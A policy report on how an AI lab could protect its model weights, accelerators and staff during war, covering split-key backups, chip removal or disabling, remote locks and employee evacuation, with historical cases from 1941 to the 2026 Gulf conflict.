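When an enemy captures a holder, it often gains that holder's share of the key and the owner loses it. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, the owner can still recover it after two such captures, while the enemy is one share short. After the first capture, the remaining holders should rebuild the key somewhere safe, re-encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy the copies encrypted under the old one. Otherwise the enemy can keep its share and wait to capture more.

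To compare the benefit with the alternatives, suppose that in a year of war each place holding a key or a share has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 5% chance of an enemy copying what is there, and that all these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key for good | Chance that an enemy gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One key in one place | 10% | 5% |
| Full copies in five places | 0.001% | 23% |
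| Three-of-five shares | 0.86% | 0.12% |

Extra copies of the whole key repeat the old problem, in which protection against loss makes theft easier. Splitting it improves both.

The figures depend on the holders being independent, and putting them in five countries does not guarantee that. Five employees in five countries may all answer to one chief executive, whom one court or one kidnapper can pressure. Five allied governments may do as the strongest of them asks. A lab with a site in the Gulf might give one share to its headquarters and the rest to a bank, a law firm, a university and a partner company, each in a different country, with no more than two of the five holders under any one government's influence. It should also keep the shares out of the building that holds the encrypted copy.

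Each share is about 32 bytes, short enough to send over a very poor connection or read out over a secure telephone during recovery. The machine that combines three shares briefly holds the whole key, so it should be far from the fighting and watched by more than one person. RAND's ban on key retrieval at its highest security level might forbid this arrangement, since a set of shares abroad is arguably a way to retrieve a lost key.

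### Choosing a backup

The main choices are a cold backup (encrypted drives in a vault with no machines attached), a second site that already runs the model, custody by an allied government, and no backup.

| Choice | Time until the model runs again | What someone who seizes the backup gets | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold backup | Days if accelerators are ready, otherwise weeks or months | Scrambled data, unless they also have the key | Drives, a vault and couriers |
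| Running second site | Minutes or hours | Readable weights, if they take the machines while running | Accelerators and full security in two places |
| Ally's custody | Whatever the ally allows | Depends on who holds the key | The ally's influence over the model |
| No backup | Months of new training | Nothing | The model itself, if the site goes |

Whether a cold backup is worth having depends largely on encryption. The invented figures from earlier are a 5% yearly chance that a strike destroys the only copy, $2 billion to retrain the model, and a $20 billion loss if an enemy gets the weights. A backup that survives saves 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million a year on average. If it is unencrypted and has a 5% chance of theft, it adds an expected loss of $1 billion, and the lab would be better off without it. With encryption and three-of-five key shares, a thief needs both the drive and the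 key. If the key has a 0.12% chance of theft and the two thefts are independent, the expected loss falls to about $1.2 million.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because a spy agency that can rob a vault can probably also find the people who hold the key shares. If one in ten thefts of the drive also yielded the key, the expected loss would be $100 million, which would cancel the whole benefit. Effort is therefore better spent on separating the drive from the key than on strengthening the vault.

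A running second site is the only option that avoids a long interruption. According to Amazon Web Services, PrivatBank moved all its operations to Amazon's cloud and kept a full backup at a second site. Microsoft's *Old assumptions won't protect us* describes a Ukrainian grid operator that had already moved to Microsoft's cloud when an attack hit its data centre. Its staff kept balancing the national grid from cars fitted with satellite dishes. For a model that already serves the public, a second site may cost little extra, because the lab needs accelerators in several places anyway and customers pay for them. A second site is a much worse idea for an unreleased model, because the weights would be readable in the memory of more machines, in a country with its own interests, just to avoid an interruption that no customer would notice.

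An ally can offer guards, air defence and diplomatic influence that no company has, but it may also want the model. Once war has started, a government storing the weights may ask for the key in return for further help, and the lab will have no leverage to refuse. The lab can keep most of the benefit by giving the ally the encrypted drive and at most one share of the key. It should put the terms in writing beforehand, including what happens if its home government and its management disagree about who may collect the drive.

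Having no backup makes sense in two cases. The first is when the lab will soon replace the model, or anyone can download a free one that is nearly as good. The second is when the model is so dangerous that its capture would be far worse than its loss. On the figures above, and assuming the drive and key are independent, a split-key backup is worthwhile unless capture would cause at least about $1.7 trillion in harm. A lab that believes its model is that dangerous should probably also ask whether to keep the original in an exposed country.

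It makes sense for most labs to keep a cold backup of every important model, with split keys, in each of two countries, chosen so that no single enemy is able and willing to attack both. Live second sites make sense only for models already on sale. The cold backups cost almost nothing compared with a training run.

### What else a usable copy needs

To run the model from a copy of the weights, the lab also needs the code that defines the model's architecture, the table that turns text into numbers and back, and the settings that spread the weights across many chips. It needs the exact versions of the supporting software, because a small mismatch can make the answers worse without causing an obvious error. It also needs the filters that block dangerous requests, which engineers in a hurry to restore service may be tempted to leave out.

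A lab needs more to continue research than to serve customers, including the training code, the training data and the full checkpoint. These contain many of the lab's algorithmic insights, so a backup meant only for serving customers should leave them out. A lab that wants both kinds of backup can store them in separate places under different keys, so that someone who gets into the customer backup can run the model but does not learn how to build the next one.

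Computing power is the hardest part to store. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, eleven can just hold two terabytes of weights. In practice a lab would use two servers with eight accelerators each, to leave room for users' requests. At 2025 prices these would cost around a million dollars. Two servers could keep the model available to the lab's own researchers, or to a government that relied on it, but serving millions of customers takes thousands of accelerators, which nobody can buy in a week. A contract that reserves capacity at a foreign cloud provider would help, if the provider honours it when every other customer in the region wants the same machines.

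The reserved chips also have to match the model's software, which engineers tune for one family of accelerators. Moving that software from Google's chips to Nvidia's can take weeks of work by people who may be stuck in the war zone. It is better to do that work in advance and store the adapted software with the weights.

Finally, somebody has to try restoring the copy. The South Korean data centre had said that it backed up more than 60% of its main systems' data every day, but agencies kept discovering losses after the fire. A lab can detect a damaged drive by comparing digital fingerprints of the stored files every month, without decrypting them. A missing settings file will only show up in a full rehearsal, in which three holders combine their shares and the model answers questions on the reserved machines.

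## Moving chips, plants and materials

A lab can copy its weights abroad, but it has to physically move its accelerators to keep them. Owners of factories and nuclear materials have faced the same problem. In past wars and crises, they often saved small, valuable stocks but managed to move only parts of their plants.

### The Soviet evacuation of 1941

After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet Union moved much of its arms industry by rail to the Volga, the Urals and Siberia. Factories had no plans for the move because suggesting that an invader might get into Soviet territory had become treasonous (Harrison, *Barbarossa*, 1992).

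Historians still disagree about how many plants the Soviet Union evacuated. Potemkina and Klimanov (2020), in *The Modern Russian Historiography of the Evacuation of Industry*, cite a common figure of 1,523 enterprises and estimates that 1,200 to just over 1,300 of them restarted. They found no study that explains what happened to the rest. They also say that historians often confuse a whole enterprise with a trainload of its machines, and that many documents remain secret. Mikhailova (2018), in *Эвакуация промышленности в годы Великой Отечественной войны и рост городов России*, counted 2,139 enterprises in the evacuation council's files.

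Arms plants went first. Almost every plant under the ministries for aircraft, ammunition, guns, tanks and mortars moved, according to Mikhailova. Troop trains heading west had priority even over arms shipments, so evacuation trains sometimes waited in sidings for days, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*. Crews destroyed the equipment and stocks they could not move.

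The best figures on losses come from the evacuation of the Soviet tank industry in 1941. *Эвакуация предприятий советской танковой промышленности в 1941 г* (Ermolov, 2010) uses declassified archives to compare what the planners ordered with what arrived.

| Plants | Circumstances | Equipment | Workers who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel-engine shop of the Kirov works, Leningrad | Left in July, before the front came close | All 1,022 machines arrived | 3,260, the entire staff |
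| Plant No. 183, Kharkov | Nine days to finish, after the first plan failed | 320 wagons still missing in late December | 2,859 of the 17,988 employed in 1940 |
| Three Moscow plants | Fighting did not interrupt the loading | 470 of 3,513 wagons still missing in January | About 3,500 of 11,527 staff |

The Kharkov plan of 12 September was designed to keep tank production going during the move. Four plants, three in Kharkov and one in Mariupol, would get 14,090 wagons, move half their machines, and restart them in the east before moving the other half. Three weeks later the front was so close that Moscow ordered everything out at once. The Leningrad tank shops had even less time, because German troops cut the last railway three days after the evacuation order of 26 August.

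Output fell sharply while the factories were being moved. According to Harrison, Soviet plants built more than 2,200 aircraft a month in the third quarter of 1941 and just over 1,000 in the fourth. Plant No. 183 assembled 25 tanks in the Urals in December from parts it had brought with it, and passed its old monthly output in March 1942, about five months after leaving Kharkov. Ermolov says all the main tank plants had passed their old output by then. But the historian Melnikov, as summarised by Potemkina and Klimanov, thinks the Urals tank industry was not running properly until mid-1943.

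Much of the evacuated Soviet cargo never reached a factory. Potemkina (2023), in *Советский опыт управления эвакогрузами в 1941–1942 гг*, describes thousands of wagons that arrived without papers, so nobody knew whose machines were inside. In March 1942, about 30 of them had been standing at the station in Ufa for four or five months while the equipment rusted or was looted. One Leningrad tank plant moved to Chkalov, where it built no tanks and had not finished unpacking when it had to move again to Omsk.

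Most of the plants that did well moved into existing plants. About 66% of the enterprises Mikhailova studied went to sites belonging to the same ministry, which were likely to have suitable buildings and people who knew the trade. Others went to theatres, churches and warehouses. The receiving areas were short of housing, food, electricity and labour, and the move strained the Urals for years.

### Heavy water and uranium

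Nuclear materials were much easier to save. In early 1940 the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro owned the only large stock of heavy water, a rare form of water that physicists wanted for the first reactors. Jacques Allier, a French banker who worked for military intelligence, persuaded the company to hand over all of it, about 185 kilograms in 26 cans. It reached Paris in March, a few weeks before Germany invaded Norway.

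When German tanks broke into France in May, officials hid the cans in a bank vault and then in a prison in central France. In mid-June Allier ordered them to Bordeaux, where a British liaison officer, the Earl of Suffolk, had found a coal ship called the *Broompark*. It sailed on 19 June with the cans and the physicists who knew how to use them, and reached Falmouth two days later, less than a week after Allier's order.

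In 1939, scientists warned Edgar Sengier, the head of the Belgian mining company Union Minière, that his uranium might be useful for a weapon. In the second half of 1940, with Belgium under occupation and without a request from any government, his company shipped about 1,200 tons of rich ore from the Belgian Congo to New York, where it was stored in steel drums in a warehouse on Staten Island. In September 1942 an American colonel, Kenneth Nichols, bought all of it for the atomic bomb project in a meeting of about half an hour. The Germans captured a large stock of uranium that Union Minière had kept in Belgium, and Allied troops found about 1,100 tons of it in Germany in April 1945.

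In Project Sapphire, the United States removed enriched uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994, in peacetime but soon after the country's previous government had collapsed. Kazakh officials had found the uranium in 1992 at the Ulba plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire*. It had little protection. The plant's director, Mette, told American diplomats about it in stages, and in December 1993 he sent them a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos", an amount sufficient for about 20 bombs, according to War on the Rocks. The National Security Archive reports that American officials believed Iran and Iraq were searching the region for bomb material.

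The two governments then spent months preparing. According to a report declassified by DTRA, an American defence agency, three C-5 transport aircraft brought the team and its equipment to Kazakhstan on 9 and 10 October 1994, and repackaging began on 14 October. The material weighed about 2,200 kilograms and consisted of metal, pellets, fuel rods, contaminated graphite and residues. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms as the weight of the enriched uranium and 21 November as the date of its transfer to Tennessee. It also states that Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, began the project with Russia's full knowledge. Packing and flying out two tonnes of material therefore took six weeks, with no enemy nearby and both governments helping.

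These stocks were small or at least simple to load, but weight cannot be the whole explanation, since Sengier's ore weighed as much as a small ship. The ore also sat on Staten Island for nearly two years without losing its value, whereas a machine tool in a field in the Urals was useless until it had a floor, electricity and an operator. Accelerators are about as portable as the ore, but they depend as much as the machine tools did on what is available at the destination.

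### Emptying a 100-megawatt site

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips use a little over 200 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site would therefore hold about 50,000. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, which gives

50,000 / 72 ≈ 700 racks

Each rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes, so together they weigh about 950 tonnes, less than Sengier's ore. If network switches, storage and other equipment add 150 racks of one tonne each, the site has 850 racks weighing about 1,100 tonnes. Newer racks draw more power, so a site of the same size would have fewer.

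A large lorry can carry about 24 tonnes, but the crates are bulky and a full rack costs around $3 million, so a careful mover might load ten racks per lorry and use 85 lorries. By rail, at 20 tonnes a wagon, the whole site would fit in 55 wagons. In 1941, planners wanted 3,000 wagons for Plant No. 183 alone.

Disconnecting the racks takes longer than driving them away. A team has to shut each one down, drain the coolant, detach the hoses, power leads and fibre cables, unbolt the rack, roll it to the loading dock and crate it. Nobody appears to have published a time for doing this in an emergency. If four people need four hours per rack, the job takes 3,400 team-hours, and the number of days is

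850 × 4 / (teams × hours worked per day)

| Teams working at once | People needed for two ten-hour shifts | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 34 |
| 20 | 160 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 320 | 4.25 |

Few data centres have 160 people on site who can do this, and some would rightly leave in a crisis. The owner would also need 850 shock-absorbing crates in the right place. The Kharkov planners got details like these right on paper.

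A faster method is to take only the trays that hold the accelerators. Each GB200 rack has 18 of these trays, with four accelerators apiece, so the site has 12,600 trays. At a guess of 30 kilograms each, the trays weigh about 380 tonnes in total and fit in some 20 lorries. If two people can pull and box a tray in ten minutes, 20 pairs working 20 hours a day would finish in a little over five days. The owner would have 50,000 accelerators but no racks to put them in.

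All these figures assume open roads, fuel and drivers. The army may want the same lorries, as the Soviet army wanted the trains.

### Power and cooling at the destination

After successfully removing 850 racks, the owner needs a new 100-megawatt electricity supply to run them and a way to get rid of nearly the same amount of heat.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (before allowing for the war), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning and land permits. Waiting times for large transformers in North America average more than two years. Companies can generate their own power with gas turbines, but these usually take one to two years to buy and install, and large turbines take longer. The quickest case Phillips-Robins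 and colleagues describe is the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which got 147 megawatts in 13 months.

Chips packed in nine days could therefore sit in a warehouse for two years. Owners replace such equipment every three to six years. If the chips have a useful life of five years, two years in storage would use up 40% of it, while rivals bought faster chips. On these figures, cutting the packing time from nine days to four would make little difference.

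Even an expensive removal would pay for itself quickly if the destination were ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with chips of this generation earns nearly $200 million a month once it is running fully. But hardly anyone leaves 100 megawatts idle. A Wall Street analyst told the researchers that any site with electricity for accelerators will find customers, even if the electricity is expensive. Building and powering an empty hall costs about a quarter as much as the computing equipment that would fill it, based on their figure that equipment makes up 80% of the upfront cost. The hall's owner would be under constant pressure to fill it.

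Splitting the racks up is more realistic. In 1941 the planners divided the equipment of the Kharkov Tractor Works among five existing plants because the machines were more useful separately than as one factory, and Ermolov thinks they were right. Racks are far more interchangeable than machine tools. Ten sites with ten spare megawatts each could take 70 accelerator racks apiece and use them to serve customers, though not easily for one large training run. The sites would need liquid cooling and floors that can bear about two tonnes per square metre, which many older data centres lack. The racks could also go to a site whose owner is about to retire old chips and can free up their power early. The lab would have to agree on this with the owner beforehand, including who pays and whose work stops.

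For most sites, removing the chips makes sense only with weeks of warning and a written promise of electricity elsewhere. A lab worried about a region would do better to send its next order of chips to another country.

### Remove, abandon, disable or destroy

The times in this table are for the 100-megawatt site with 20 teams or pairs, except where the work needs only a few people.

| Choice | Time | What a captor gets | What the owner keeps |
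|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the racks | 8.5 days | A building with power and cooling | The equipment, idle until it has power |
| Remove the trays | Just over 5 days | Racks without accelerators | The accelerators, without racks |
| Abandon the site | None | A working data centre, if it can run one | Perhaps an insurance payment |
| Disable the machines | Minutes to a day | Equipment that needs repair or spare parts | Equipment it can restart if it gets the site back |
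| Destroy the accelerators | More than a day | Scrap and a few useful parts | Nothing |

Abandoning the site is the right choice whenever staying would endanger people. The captor may also gain little, since an army could struggle to run the site. Insurance may cover some of the loss, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million per $100 million insured. At that price, covering 700 racks worth $3 million each would cost $105 million.

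Destroying the chips by hand is slow. If two people need three minutes to pull out a tray and wreck its accelerators, 20 pairs would need more than 31 hours for all 12,600 trays. A fire would be quicker, but it could kill people in or near the building. Either way, the owner would lose about $2 billion of equipment that it might have recovered after a ceasefire, or after learning that the enemy had taken another road.

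Disabling leaves both possibilities open. In 1940 the British government made drivers immobilise parked cars so that any German paratroopers who landed could not use them, and many drivers removed the rotor arm, a part that fits in a pocket. Engineers could similarly carry off the control units for the cooling pumps, which takes minutes, or the switches that link the accelerators in each rack, which takes most of a day. A captor with good engineers and access to the market might replace these parts within weeks. A state under sanctions could take much longer.

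How much effort a lab should spend on its chips depends on who might seize them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China produced only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, so 50,000 working accelerators would be very valuable to it. Even so, captured chips lose value every year, and wiped chips do not contain the lab's discoveries. If a lab has only a few hours and a few volunteers, it should deal with the weights and keys first, then disable the cooling, and leave the accelerators where they are.

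### Switching machines off from a distance

A remote lock would let an owner disable equipment after everyone had left. This has been done with farm machinery. In 2022 Russian troops looted tractors and combine harvesters worth about $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and took some more than a thousand kilometres to Chechnya. According to CNN, the thieves found the machines had been locked remotely, though they might still be able to sell the parts or bypass the lock.

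The best-known case in the chip industry is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It prints them with machines from the Dutch company ASML, each about the size of a bus and priced at around $200 million or more. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable these machines remotely if China invaded, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials of this. Nobody has demonstrated the mechanism in public. Remote shutdown may not matter much, because the machines need constant servicing and spare parts from ASML. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invader would find the factories inoperable, since they depend on daily contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

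AI accelerators need less care from their maker, so cutting off support would work more slowly. American politicians have mostly discussed location checks, as a way to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring them on exported AI chips. One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's distance is at most

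300 km × delay in milliseconds / 2

A chip that replies to the server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. If the reply takes longer, the chip may still be nearby, because network congestion can delay the signal.

In an invasion, the location check mainly helps if the invading army ships the chips home and connects them there. Chips that the army runs where it found them still pass, because they have not moved. If the army unplugs the network, the server receives no response, just as it would after a power cut.

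An expiring licence would do more, because the chip would run only while it held a recent permission signed by whoever controls the lock. With 30-day licences, a captor could use the chips for at most 30 days unless it broke the protection. Shorter licences would stop a captor sooner but cause more accidental shutdowns, as would the expiring keys a lab could use for its weights. No major accelerator is publicly known to have such a lock.

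The main objection to a kill switch is that somebody else could use it. A government could order the maker to switch off an ally's data centres during a trade dispute, and anyone who stole the signing key could disable far more chips than any army could capture. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit a built-in way to disable hardware. Nvidia had commercial reasons to say so, since Chinese regulators had summoned it a few days earlier over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China, but the argument is sound. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software, which avoids most of the problem because customers can choose whether to install it.

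A lock controlled by the chips' owner would be less dangerous than one controlled by the maker or a government. If a lab could issue licences only for its own machines, someone who stole its key could shut down that lab's data centres but not the whole industry's. The lab would still have to protect the key from insiders, and a host state might refuse to let in chips that a foreign company can switch off. Until such hardware exists, a lab should assume that any accelerator it leaves intact will work for whoever controls the building and has enough electricity.

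## Evacuating and protecting staff

Staff are harder to move than weights or chips, because they have families and may refuse to go. A captor can also force them to reveal what they know. An evacuation plan has to keep them safe and ensure that anyone the enemy captures cannot unlock the models.

### Whom the plan must cover

| Group | Why a captor might want them | What the lab should do early |
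|---|---|---|
| Holders of keys or key shares | They can help unlock the weights | Cancel their access, then help them leave |
| Researchers who can train models | They carry algorithmic insights in their heads | Base them outside exposed countries |
| Operators of power, cooling and machines | The site may not run without them | Keep only a few volunteers, with their own transport |
| Guards, cleaners, drivers and other contractors | They know the building and its routines | Give them the same warnings and offers as employees |
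| Families | Threats against them put pressure on staff | Offer them the first seats |

A company can easily overlook local employees, who may be in any of these groups. Unlike a foreign manager with a home to return to, a technician hired locally may have elderly parents nearby and no visa for another country.

### Zaporizhzhia after its capture

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in south-eastern Ukraine on 4 March 2022, along with many of its staff. The plant had about 11,500 employees before the war. Nuclear fuel needs cooling even when a reactor is off, so the staff could not all leave.

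Ukrainian employees at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant kept working under Russian military commanders, who sometimes barred them from parts of the plant such as the water intakes, according to the news agency MIA. The plant's fire brigade shrank from 150 people to 80. In late April, specialists from a unit of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom arrived and demanded daily reports on "confidential issues", according to Ukrinform's *Rosatom trying to take full control of Zaporizhzhia NPP*.

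The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023) describes how Russia took over management of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russian authorities detained the plant's director general from 30 September to 3 October 2022, and his deputy for personnel from 11 to 17 October. In October Russia also announced that a new Moscow-based company had taken over the plant. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, pressed staff to sign contracts to keep their jobs, while the Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, urged them not to. On 30 November the chief engineer told inspectors that he had signed and was now the plant's director.

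By January 2023 about a third of the operational staff had left. Those who remained worked extra shifts, received conflicting orders and often had no family nearby. The IAEA warned that the resulting fatigue made human error more likely. Energoatom paid the staff in Ukrainian hryvnia, but from 1 January shops in the occupied area accepted only roubles. No accident released radiation that affected the public in that first year, and the IAEA partly credited the staff.

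Truth Hounds, a human-rights organisation, describes much worse treatment. It documented at least 226 unlawful detentions of residents and plant employees, with routine beatings, electric shocks and threats to relatives. The Kyiv Independent reports that 78 of these detainees worked at the plant, and that the occupiers forbade Ukrainian workers to leave because of their expertise. In *They beat us all night*, an article by the Ukrainian news site LIGA.net, a Truth Hounds researcher relays an operator's account of being beaten all night and then told by his captors that his shift began in two hours.

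The IAEA is a better source on the plant's equipment than on coercion of its staff, because the agency's experts cannot always speak to them privately. In *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), the agency reported that security personnel still sometimes prevented open conversations.

On 1 February 2024 the plant shut out everyone still employed by Energoatom. Accounts differ on how many people remained. An AFP story on SpaceWar gives 4,500 employees of the Russian operator. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Associated Press that staffing had fallen to between 2,000 and 3,000, according to the Arunachal Times. The plant had 800 vacancies later that year, according to the IAEA.

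Working at the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has remained dangerous. In July 2026 a drone killed the chief engineer and his driver, according to Rosatom (World Nuclear News, *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP*, 2026). A month later a drone exploded at a staff bus stop, killing one person and injuring fifteen (Xinhua, *IAEA condemns attack targeting Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff*, 2026). In November another drone killed an electrician on his way to work (Katola, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, 2026). Rosatom blamed Ukraine for the November attack, but the IAEA did not say who was responsible.

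Unlike a nuclear plant, a data centre needs no constant attention to protect the public once its machines are off. A lab therefore has no good reason to ask operators to keep working for a captor, and should instruct them in its plan to shut down the machines and leave.

### How the victors of 1945 took German experts

Near the end of the Second World War, American and British teams searched Germany for scientists as well as documents and laboratories. The American Alsos mission hunted for nuclear physicists, and the British held ten of them for about six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge that had microphones hidden in its rooms. Under Operation Paperclip, the United States recruited roughly 1,600 German specialists over the following years. Some experts went west willingly, while others first spent time in detention, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*.

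The Soviet Union first put many German experts to work in its own zone of Germany, then decided to move them. About two weeks before the move, the Soviet official in charge received a list of 2,200 specialists sorted by field, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. On the night of 21 to 22 October 1946, soldiers rounded up some 2,300 experts and their families and sent them east. The Soviet Union took around 3,000 German experts in all between 1945 and 1947.

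The CIA report *Soviet Deportation of Junkers' Employees* describes the deportation from Dessau, where Junkers built aircraft. At about four in the morning, armed Russians entered the homes of some 700 employees and told them to pack. Others closed the railways and seized the telephone and telegraph offices so that nobody could warn the rest. The report dates this one night later than most accounts do. Two weeks earlier, 38 specialists, said to be the company's whole testing team, had left by air.

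Most of the people the Soviet Union took had technical training but no university degree. A captor of an AI lab might likewise want the engineers who keep a cluster running as much as the famous researchers. The soldiers also went to people's homes, where office guards could not have protected them. A lab should keep home addresses, organisation charts and lists of who knows what off the exposed site, because together they would show a captor whom to take and where to find them. Many researchers' names are already public on their papers.

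### Paid work for Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, foreign governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The United States and its partners responded by paying for civilian research in the scientists' own countries. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), the United States had appropriated $227 million since 1994 for two centres that funded this research, one in Russia and one in Ukraine.

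The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the Russian centre had improved international security by giving scientists meaningful work, which also countered the demoralisation that might push them towards unfriendly governments. But the centre's officials acknowledged to the Council that the grants did not necessarily occupy the scientists full-time.

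Later audits of separate programmes run by the US Energy Department were harsher. Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* summarises a 1999 GAO audit, which found that one programme had spent 63% of its money in the United States and that some of the scientists kept helping weapons programmes in Russia and elsewhere. GAO returned to the subject in 2007, and Digges (2008) reported that in many cases the money had gone to people too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, and had helped Russia and Ukraine train new scientists.

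This evidence doesn't show how many scientists would have sold their knowledge without the grants. The idea still looks worth copying, since the sums are small compared with the cost of a training run and a lab knows whom it employs. A lab could promise staff who flee a real job elsewhere. Unpaid engineers with families to support are easier to recruit, so it could also keep paying those who stay behind, as long as sanctions allow it and the payments don't put them in danger.

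### Who should leave first?

Some planners would evacuate the people with the most knowledge first, because the capture of a researcher who knows how to train a frontier model could harm many people far beyond the site. Such researchers are also in more danger themselves, as the Soviet list of 1946 shows.

A seat on an evacuation bus shouldn't depend on someone's value to the company. A guard faces the same missiles as a researcher, and both are there because the company employed them. Favouring researchers could also backfire. Technicians who expect to be left behind may leave before anyone has shut down the machines, or feel no loyalty to the lab if a captor offers them a contract.

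The two views conflict much less when there are enough seats, which is a strong reason to start early. Globes' *Wix evacuates nearly 1,000 Ukrainian staff and families* (2022) reports that before Russia's invasion, the website-building company Wix moved a handful of employees critical to its infrastructure from Ukraine to Poland and offered the rest a stay in Turkey.

If seats run short, the lab should rank people by the danger they face. This favours well-known researchers, because captors will look for them, as well as families with small children and people who could not reach a shelter. Key holders move down the list once the lab has cancelled their keys, though they may still be in danger from captors who don't know this.

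### Moving staff out of Ukraine and the Gulf

Most technology workers in Ukraine did not leave before the invasion of 24 February 2022, even when their employers offered to pay. At one of the largest employers, no more than 10% left, according to Globes' *Against Ukraine's tech industry, Putin has already won*. Employees were mostly indifferent unless the company booked flights and hotels for them. Australian Jewish News' *Tech firms scramble to save Ukrainian employees* (2022) reports that about 5% of the 40 staff at BigID, a data-protection company, had left the country a week before the invasion. At Verbit, a transcription company, about 15 of 37 had left by the first morning of the invasion.

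Wix did book the travel. Globes wrote that it had evacuated most of its staff, but the company's president gave lower figures. He told O'Brien, in *Chartered buses, salary advances, hotlines*, that 45 of about 900 employees went to Kraków and 200 to Turkey. The company had also hired buses in advance, and more than 30 volunteers from its Lithuanian offices met people at the Polish border. By early March it had evacuated roughly another quarter of its staff. About half were still in Ukraine, some because they were stuck in dangerous areas and others because they wanted to stay.

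Waiting until the day of an attack makes evacuation harder, as another company, Plus500, found. Two weeks before the attack, it offered to evacuate its 40 Ukrainian employees to Bulgaria, but they were afraid to go and some refused. When the bombing began and the company started the evacuation, the airspace was closed, the army had drafted its bus drivers, and Ukraine had barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving.

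Companies in the Gulf had almost no time to evacuate staff. Google's cloud division finished a large sales event in Dubai on a Friday in late February 2026, and the missile and drone attacks began hours later. To Vima's *Google's rush to get 1,000 of its people out of Dubai* reports that more than 1,000 attendees were stranded when the airspace closed. TrendForce's *Middle East Escalation Hits Tech* (2026) mentions only dozens of stranded Google employees, most of them from the region. Another company chartered aircraft for about 1,000 staff and relatives, and the first flights left from Oman, which people could reach by road. Several people said their employers had not warned them about the risk of war.

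During air attacks, a lab's staff may be safer at home or in a shelter than on a crowded road to the border. An approaching army is a much stronger reason to leave. In the US-Iran war, defenders intercepted most of the missiles and drones fired at the UAE, and people in Dubai were returning to work by the middle of the week. Nvidia and Amazon temporarily closed their Dubai offices, according to Kolodny, Elias and Palmer's *Nvidia, Amazon temporarily close Dubai offices, Google employees stranded amid US-Iran war*. Later, companies in the city's financial district sent people home after a drone fell near the airport and reports named American technology firms as targets, according to EnterpriseAM's *DIFC offices evacuate, while some revert to remote work protocols*.

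### Preparing people to leave

Employers in most countries must take reasonable steps to protect people at work, and often on business trips, but they cannot force employees to leave their own country. An evacuation plan should therefore begin with employees' consent. The lab can ask every employee each year whether they and their families would go, and what would stop them. Nobody should lose pay for refusing, but the lab can still withdraw access to the weights from anyone who stays.

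The 245 Wix employees who left early brought 195 relatives, or about 0.8 each. At that rate, a site with 300 employees would need 540 seats, or eleven 50-seat buses. This could be too few, because employees with large families may have been less willing to leave early. The lab should also expect many people to stay, and prepare to support them. Before the invasion, the games company Ubisoft paid its staff in Ukraine in advance in case the banks failed, and set up an emergency communication system. A lab could also stock food and water and provide a satellite telephone.

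Visas have to cover the whole family and at least two routes out. This is especially important in the Gulf. Most UAE residents are foreigners, and an Indian technician may need different papers from an American manager to enter the same neighbouring country. The lab should also arrange months of housing. Wix first planned to keep people in Turkey for two weeks, but they could not go back.

Conscription laws can bar some employees from leaving the country while their families are still free to go. A lab should find out in peacetime which employees would be liable for service, and offer them a transfer before any emergency law takes effect. It must not help anyone evade the draft. Some governments exempt workers in essential industries, so the lab can ask whether its operators would qualify. An exemption may not include permission to leave the country, however.

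Labs should offer to move employees' families first, while a false alarm would mean little more than an unplanned trip. Moving them early makes it harder for a captor to threaten them and leaves more seats for later evacuations. But separation strains employees, as the IAEA found at Zaporizhzhia, so they need a firm date for joining their families.

Before employees travel, the lab should cancel their access and give them clean laptops and phones, so that anyone who searches them at a checkpoint finds nothing useful. Staff at the destination can restore access after confirming each person's identity face to face. The few operators who stay to shut down the site should be able to lock the machines but not unlock them, so that a captor cannot force them to undo the lock.

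### When someone is caught

A captor may hurt a key holder until she cooperates, so the lab must ensure that she cannot unlock anything alone. Splitting the key achieves this only if the holders stay apart. Suppose any three of five holders can rebuild the key, and each has a 10% chance of capture on the way out. If they travel separately and the risks are independent, the chance that a captor gets at least three is about 0.9%. If three of them share a bus that has the same 10% risk of capture, the chance rises to 10%.

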